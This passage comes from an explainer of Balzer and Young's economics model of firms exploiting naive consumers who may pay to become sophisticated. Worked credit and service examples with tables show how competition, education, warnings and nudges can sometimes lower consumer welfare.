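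3. If the efficient action does not meet this condition, the firm has to choose a less efficient one. Let L(x) be the smallest surplus it must give up. It then earns S + x − L(x) from each naive customer.
4. Average profit is S + [1 − F(x)][x − L(x)]. The firm therefore chooses x to maximise [1 − F(x)][x − L(x)].

A larger x earns the firm more from each naive customer but leaves it with fewer of them.

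Take the credit card example again, with a lending cost of 0.60 per unit. Both selves agree about loans up to ½, so Δ = 0. A loss of x requires a loan of ½ + 2x. Each unit beyond ½ wastes 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so L(x) = 0.2x, and the company earns an extra 0.8x from each naive borrower. If nobody could become sophisticated, it would choose the largest possible loss, 0.25. (The loss was 0.15 in the original example because the price also had to attract partially naive borrowers.)

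Suppose the cost of becoming sophisticated is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.25, so F(x) = 4x. The company chooses x = 0.125, which maximises (1 − 4x) × 0.8x.

| | Everyone stays naive | People can pay to become sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Naive borrower's loan and price | 1 for 1.00 | 0.75 for 0.75 |
| Naive borrower's long-run loss | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Share who become sophisticated | none | half |
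| Company's profit from a naive borrower | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average loss per borrower, including the cost of becoming sophisticated | 0.25 | 0.094 |

The threat of losing naive customers protects even those who stay naive. But Balzer and Young prove that this threat never completely stops a firm from exploiting people if it would otherwise do so, because few customers become sophisticated when their losses are small enough.

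The borrowers who become sophisticated spend an average of 0.0625 each, purely to protect themselves. They gain nothing by the later self's preferences, because 0.75 for 0.75 and 0.50 for 0.50 are both worth 0.

### How four policies can backfire

Unlike a limit on penalties, which rules out certain contracts, the policies Balzer and Young study leave firms free to offer any contract: competition, education, later warnings and nudges. All of them help consumers if naivety is fixed, but each can hurt consumers who are able to choose to become sophisticated, because it can weaken the firm's reason to limit exploitation.

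Competition works well in the example above. Sophisticated borrowers get a loan of ½ for 0.30, which is worth 0.20 to them, and naive borrowers get a full loan for 0.60, which is worth 0.15. The loss from staying naive falls to 0.05. Balzer and Young's general condition implies that competition would raise borrowers' average welfare in this example whatever the distribution of costs.

It can do harm when lending creates little surplus. Suppose lending costs 0.95 per unit, and becoming sophisticated costs 0.10 for 70 percent of people and more than 0.25 for the rest. A monopolist keeps x just below 0.10, so nobody becomes sophisticated.

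| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated borrower, before her cost | 0 | 0.025 |
| Naive borrower | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Share who become sophisticated | none | 70% |
| Average borrower, after costs | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Competing lenders cannot hold back as a monopolist can, because a lender that offered a less harmful contract would look worse to naive borrowers and lose them to a rival. Most borrowers in a competitive market may be sophisticated because they paid to escape a worse contract, which an observer could mistake for competition curing their naivety. Balzer and Young show that whenever competition lowers consumer welfare, it increases the loss from being naive and never reduces the share of sophisticated people. They expect competition to help more reliably with goods that people use too little, such as gyms, than with temptations such as gambling.

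Education backfires if it mainly helps people who were already close to becoming sophisticated. Suppose the same borrowers face a monopolist, and a course cuts the cost of becoming sophisticated from 0.10 to 0.07 for the 70 percent. To keep everyone naive, the monopolist would have to lower x to 0.07. It earns more by raising x to 0.25 and exploiting only the other 30 percent, because 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 exceeds 0.07. The average borrower's loss, including the cost of becoming sophisticated, rises from 0.10 to 0.124.

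If the course also cut the cost for the 30 percent to 0.15, the company would choose x = 0.07 and everyone would gain. Nobody would become sophisticated, whereas 70 percent do under the harmful course. Counting sophisticated people is therefore a poor way to evaluate education. Balzer and Young show that education helps if, for any two cost levels, it does not increase the share of people above the lower level who are also above the higher one.

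Later warnings, such as cooling-off periods, give people who stayed naive a chance to become sophisticated before their choice is final. They also reduce the incentive to become sophisticated in advance. With a 25 percent chance of an effective warning, doing so saves a person 0.75x on average instead of x. In the credit example with uniform costs, the company responds by raising x from 0.125 to 0.167, and borrowers' average loss stays at 0.094. Borrowers benefit only when the chance exceeds 50 percent, because x has then reached its maximum of 0.25 and the company cannot raise it further.

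In another of Balzer and Young's examples, warnings do harm. Customers value each unit of a service at 1 when they sign and at nothing later. A unit costs 0.50 to provide up to three-quarters of the full amount and 0.80 beyond that, and the cost of becoming sophisticated is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a 50 percent chance of a warning, the firm raises x from 0.425 to 0.925, and the average loss rises from 0.335 to 0.356. Warnings are harmless for every distribution of the cost of becoming sophisticated only if the percentage gain in x − L(x) from a 1 percent increase in x never grows with x. The credit example meets this condition because the gain is always 1 percent.

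Nudges, such as reminders and defaults, help some people act as they planned. These people actually take the bait, the option they planned to choose, so its efficiency now matters to the firm. In the credit example the bait is already efficient, and a nudge simply protects the people it reaches. Where the bait is wasteful, the firm makes it more efficient as more people take it. With this new bait, the firm earns less extra profit from each naive customer, so it has less to lose if its contract leads her to become sophisticated.

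Balzer and Young illustrate this with a service that costs 0.50 per unit up to half the full amount and 1.50 per unit beyond that. Customers' values and the costs of becoming sophisticated are the same as in the warning example. As the share of customers the nudge reaches rises from 0 to 37 percent, x falls from 0.5 to 0.354 and the average loss falls from 0.375 to 0.184. Just past 37 percent, the firm switches to a much more efficient bait, and x jumps back to 0.5 and the average loss to 0.236. Customers are still better off than with no nudge, but a nudge that reaches between 37 and about 51 percent of them is worse for them than a slightly weaker one. This cannot happen if each improvement in the bait reduces the firm's gain from a small increase in x by a larger percentage than it reduces x − L(x).

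### Knowing the value of what one doesn't know

All these results assume that people correctly judge how much they would save by becoming sophisticated, even though they do not yet know what they are wrong about. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may know they are generally prone to such mistakes, or that the model summarises a longer process of experience and advice.

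The assumption matters a great deal in the credit example. If borrowers think they would save only half of x, the company maximises (1 − 2x) × 0.8x and again chooses the full loss of 0.25. Half the borrowers still pay to become sophisticated, and the average loss rises from 0.094 to 0.156. If borrowers are certain that their forecasts are right, they see nothing to gain, so none pay and all lose 0.25.

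Balzer and Young cite evidence that people respond to the stakes, such as the accurate forecasts of experienced payday borrowers. By contrast, many people keep paying small charges for subscriptions they no longer value. But the pawnshop clients in Mexico City were badly overconfident even though they stood to lose their gold.
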